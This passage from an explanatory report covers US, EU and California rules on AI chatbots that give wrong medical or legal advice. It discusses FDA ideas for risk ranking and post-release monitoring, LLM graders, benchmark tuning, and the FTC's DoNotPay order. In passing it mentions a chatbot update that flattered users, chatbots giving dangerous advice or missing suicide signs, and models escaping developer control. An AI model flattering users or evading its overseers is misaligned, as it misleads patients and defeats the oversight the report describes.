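Even when the AI is a device, the rules require the company to report only some wrong advice. Advice to stop an epilepsy drug could count as a reportable malfunction because it could kill someone if it happened again, but advice that only wastes a patient's afternoon would not. The company also only has to report failures it learns about. In the hypothetical case of the man whose bleeding turned out to be cancer, it would have nothing to report unless he or his doctor complained.

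The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, called in November 2024 for a central database of errors by generative AI. A hospital that finds an error today can't easily tell whether other hospitals have seen the same one. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use generative AI products should be responsible for them. Some questioned whether the agency should be involved, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

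A year later the committee discussed AI for mental health and raised concerns about therapy chatbots that people would use without a clinician. A clinician may notice that a patient has stopped eating or begun to talk about suicide, but a chatbot used alone has to detect these signs itself, and if it misses them, its transcript may be the only record of the failure.

### Ranking the risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

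The FDA's discussion paper may not apply to the chatbots most people use. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper does not help determine whether a given function is a device. It states only that "some or all" of the ways people now use generative AI in healthcare may fall outside the agency's focus.

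For products that are devices, the paper ranks risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- directing an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
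- taking an action under a health professional's supervision
- taking an action fully autonomously

The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Advice about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low and advice about whether chest pain needs a hospital visit ranks high, although both are only information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An AI that renews prescriptions, as in Utah, would be towards the far end of the first axis, and its place on the second would depend on the drug.

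Several details in the paper match failures that have already happened. Under the paper's approach, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. The FDA would judge realistic conversations as a whole, because a conversation that begins with information can become more directive as it goes on, as Wan's did. It would also count both sending people to hospital needlessly and failing to send them when needed as harms. ChatGPT Health made both mistakes in the Mount Sinai test.

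The agency is also considering whether to treat software for patients as more dangerous than software for professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the reason is that patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any such presumption in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), arguing that a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

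That is true, but the second axis already separates those two products. The Oxford study supports the FDA's concern, because participants chose poorly from the chatbot's suggestions even when those included the right one.

### Three ways to monitor a device

The paper describes three ways a manufacturer could check a product after release. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark tests the product passed earlier and compare the results with preset thresholds. It could have clinicians review a sample of real questions and answers. It could also track whether performance declines because the users, the data or parts of the underlying model have changed.

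Repeated benchmarks are scripted tests, and they could be good ones. According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of things to test includes whether the product avoids falsely reassuring people, asks follow-up questions, and stays within bounds over a long conversation. The benchmarks would test the finished product that patients see, whereas many outside tests reach only the underlying model. But a company that runs a benchmark every month can tune the product until it passes, and a good score is then little evidence of how the product handles questions that aren't in the test.

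Clinician review would have the same strengths and limits as in Utah, so a rule would need to set how many conversations clinicians must review, not just what percentage.

To track a decline, the company needs a measure of performance that it can calculate every day, and an open conversation has no obvious one. The share of users told to see a doctor is easy to calculate, but a fall from 30% to 20% might mean that the product has become less cautious or that it has gained younger users.

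None of the three methods involves checking what happened to patients afterwards. A device maker would still have to report injuries it learned about, but the agency will also need some patient follow-up if it wants to find late diagnoses.

In Question 20, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", meaning other AI systems, could do part of the monitoring. It expects the experts who grade benchmark answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, including when the expert "is itself an LLM" (a large language model). This is sensible, but an independent model can still miss the same errors as the model giving the advice.

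Innolitics, which has promoted this kind of grading since 2024, suggests that people could label 1,000 reports by hand instead of 10,000 and use them to train a model to judge the rest. If 1 in 100 reports contained a dangerous mistake, the 1,000 would include about 10. Ten is far too few to show whether the model catches 60% or 95% of such mistakes, so the labelled set would need many more failures than a random sample contains.

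### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The most consequential sentence in the paper is about timing. The agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is on sale. The argument for doing so depends on five premises:

1. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so tests before release can't cover everything that will matter.
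2. The product and its users keep changing, so the results of early tests go out of date.
3. Monitoring will find the serious failures that those tests missed.
4. Someone will then correct or withdraw the product quickly.
5. The benefits of earlier access outweigh the harm done in the meantime.

Early testing clearly has limits, and AI changes quickly. Tests before release missed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. A manufacturer may also depend on another company's model, which can change without the manufacturer doing anything. The paper asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files that include commitments to announce updates. It also acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

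Innolitics, which sells the testing and regulatory work that such products need, makes a fairly strong commercial case for replacing studies before release with monitoring afterward. A study before release measures one version of the product on one group of patients, months before launch and before the company has earned anything, and it can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics therefore expects the change to save manufacturers money and give the FDA more evidence.

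The claim that monitoring will find what the tests missed is weaker. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations and its maker tests 300 cases before release. The chatbot has a 22% chance of passing without a single failure, whereas a test of 3,000 cases would almost certainly find at least one. After release, people hold 100,000 conversations with it a month and clinicians read 300 of them. The clinicians have a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first month, but by the end of that month about 500 conversations will have included dangerous advice.

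Fewer people would receive dangerous advice if the maker started with a smaller release. If it allowed only 1,000 conversations in the first month and clinicians still read 300, about five people would have received such advice, and the clinicians would have at least as good a chance of finding a failure. The trade therefore looks reasonable for a product that reaches patients gradually, but much worse for one that reaches millions on its first day or whose mistakes take a year to become visible.

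Whether anyone would act quickly depends partly on the law. Lenz (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) points out that present quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, while generative AI can drift without any distinct change. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She also notes that the device centre has offered a similar exchange before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience has been reluctant to follow through. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on updates from the companies.

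Such reliance would be a problem because a company's incentives change at launch. It has to produce evidence before it can sell anything, but once it has customers, a thorough search for failures can only cost it money. An authorisation that lapsed automatically unless the company submitted its monitoring results on time would restore some of the pressure to produce evidence.

Under the trade, device makers would take on monitoring duties in exchange for early market access. Makers of general chatbots already have that access without FDA review or those duties, so the agency has nothing to offer them in exchange for monitoring. For most people who ask AI about their health, whether the chatbot is a device matters more than anything else in the paper.

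### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments until October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500, and their advice differs widely. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents model developers and healthcare systems as well as device makers, supports the two axes but wants the agency to first decide whether each function is a device. It also wants clear criteria and worked examples. It warns against sharp boundaries between risk levels because companies would design their products around the boundaries instead of the risks. That warning seems right, and it applies even more strongly to the boundary between devices and everything else.

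*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of these products. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for advice given directly to the public, because no doctor is present to share the responsibility. The FDA's discussion paper would make monitoring the manufacturer's job, though it leaves room for clinicians, hospitals and insurers to help.

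Manufacturers have sometimes resisted that job. In an earlier round of comments on AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" rules could harm patient safety and innovation, Healthcare Dive reports. If manufacturers get lighter testing before release and also persuade the agency to keep monitoring flexible, they will gain the lighter testing without accepting the monitoring duties meant to offset it.

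Formal rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. The agency may settle some questions sooner by approving individual products.

### Duties in Europe and California

Some reporting duties elsewhere don't depend on whether a chatbot is a medical device.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Starting |
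|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Serious incidents | National authority where the incident happened | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Developer of the model | Serious incidents and possible corrections | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025 |
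| California companion chatbot law | Operator of the chatbot | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for suicidal thoughts | State Office of Suicide Prevention | July 1, 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death or serious harm to health. Providers of high-risk systems will usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them.

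The postponement matters less for general chatbots, because most would not be high-risk systems anyway. The high-risk category is based on what a system is for, and includes triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who gets benefits. A chatbot that wrongly tells a woman she can't claim a benefit would probably fall outside the category, because it doesn't decide her claim. Injuries involving medical devices are still reported under Europe's separate device rules, and the AI Act adds only reports of breaches of fundamental rights.

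Developers of the most powerful models must already track and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The duty covers the models behind the leading chatbots, whatever people use them for. If a patient in France died after a chatbot encouraged her to stop a medicine, the developer might well have to report the death once it found out. Wrong advice is covered only if serious harm follows.

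From December 9, EU member states must also apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. An injured person will be able to ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and test results. It is less clear that a wrong answer would count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new rules also exclude information itself. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information, and an injured user could reply that the software that produced them is defective.

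California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition may include some general chatbots. Operators of covered chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish data from these reports, which can't contain personal information.

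The count will be hard to interpret because the law doesn't require operators to report the number of users or conversations. The law also doesn't address medical or legal mistakes, so Wan's advice about lamotrigine would not have appeared in any report. But users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives operators a reason to follow the procedures.

California also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot could give harmful medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, without triggering the reporting requirement.

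### Legal advice and the DoNotPay order

Legal advice has no equivalent of the FDA, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of making claims it couldn't support. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

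DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC finalised its order in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. It may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. It has to report to the FTC on how it complies with the order, but it does not have to report wrong answers or customers who lost money because of them.

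The order binds only DoNotPay, and the FTC's case was about advertising. The FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost a lawsuit, so the case was much easier to bring than a claim over a single piece of bad advice. New York City's chatbot would have been a poor target for a similar case, because the city warned users that the answers were not legal advice.

The FTC can also make companies explain how they look for harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to describe how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harmful effects on children and teenagers. This was a one-time request for information and did not cover medical or legal advice to adults.
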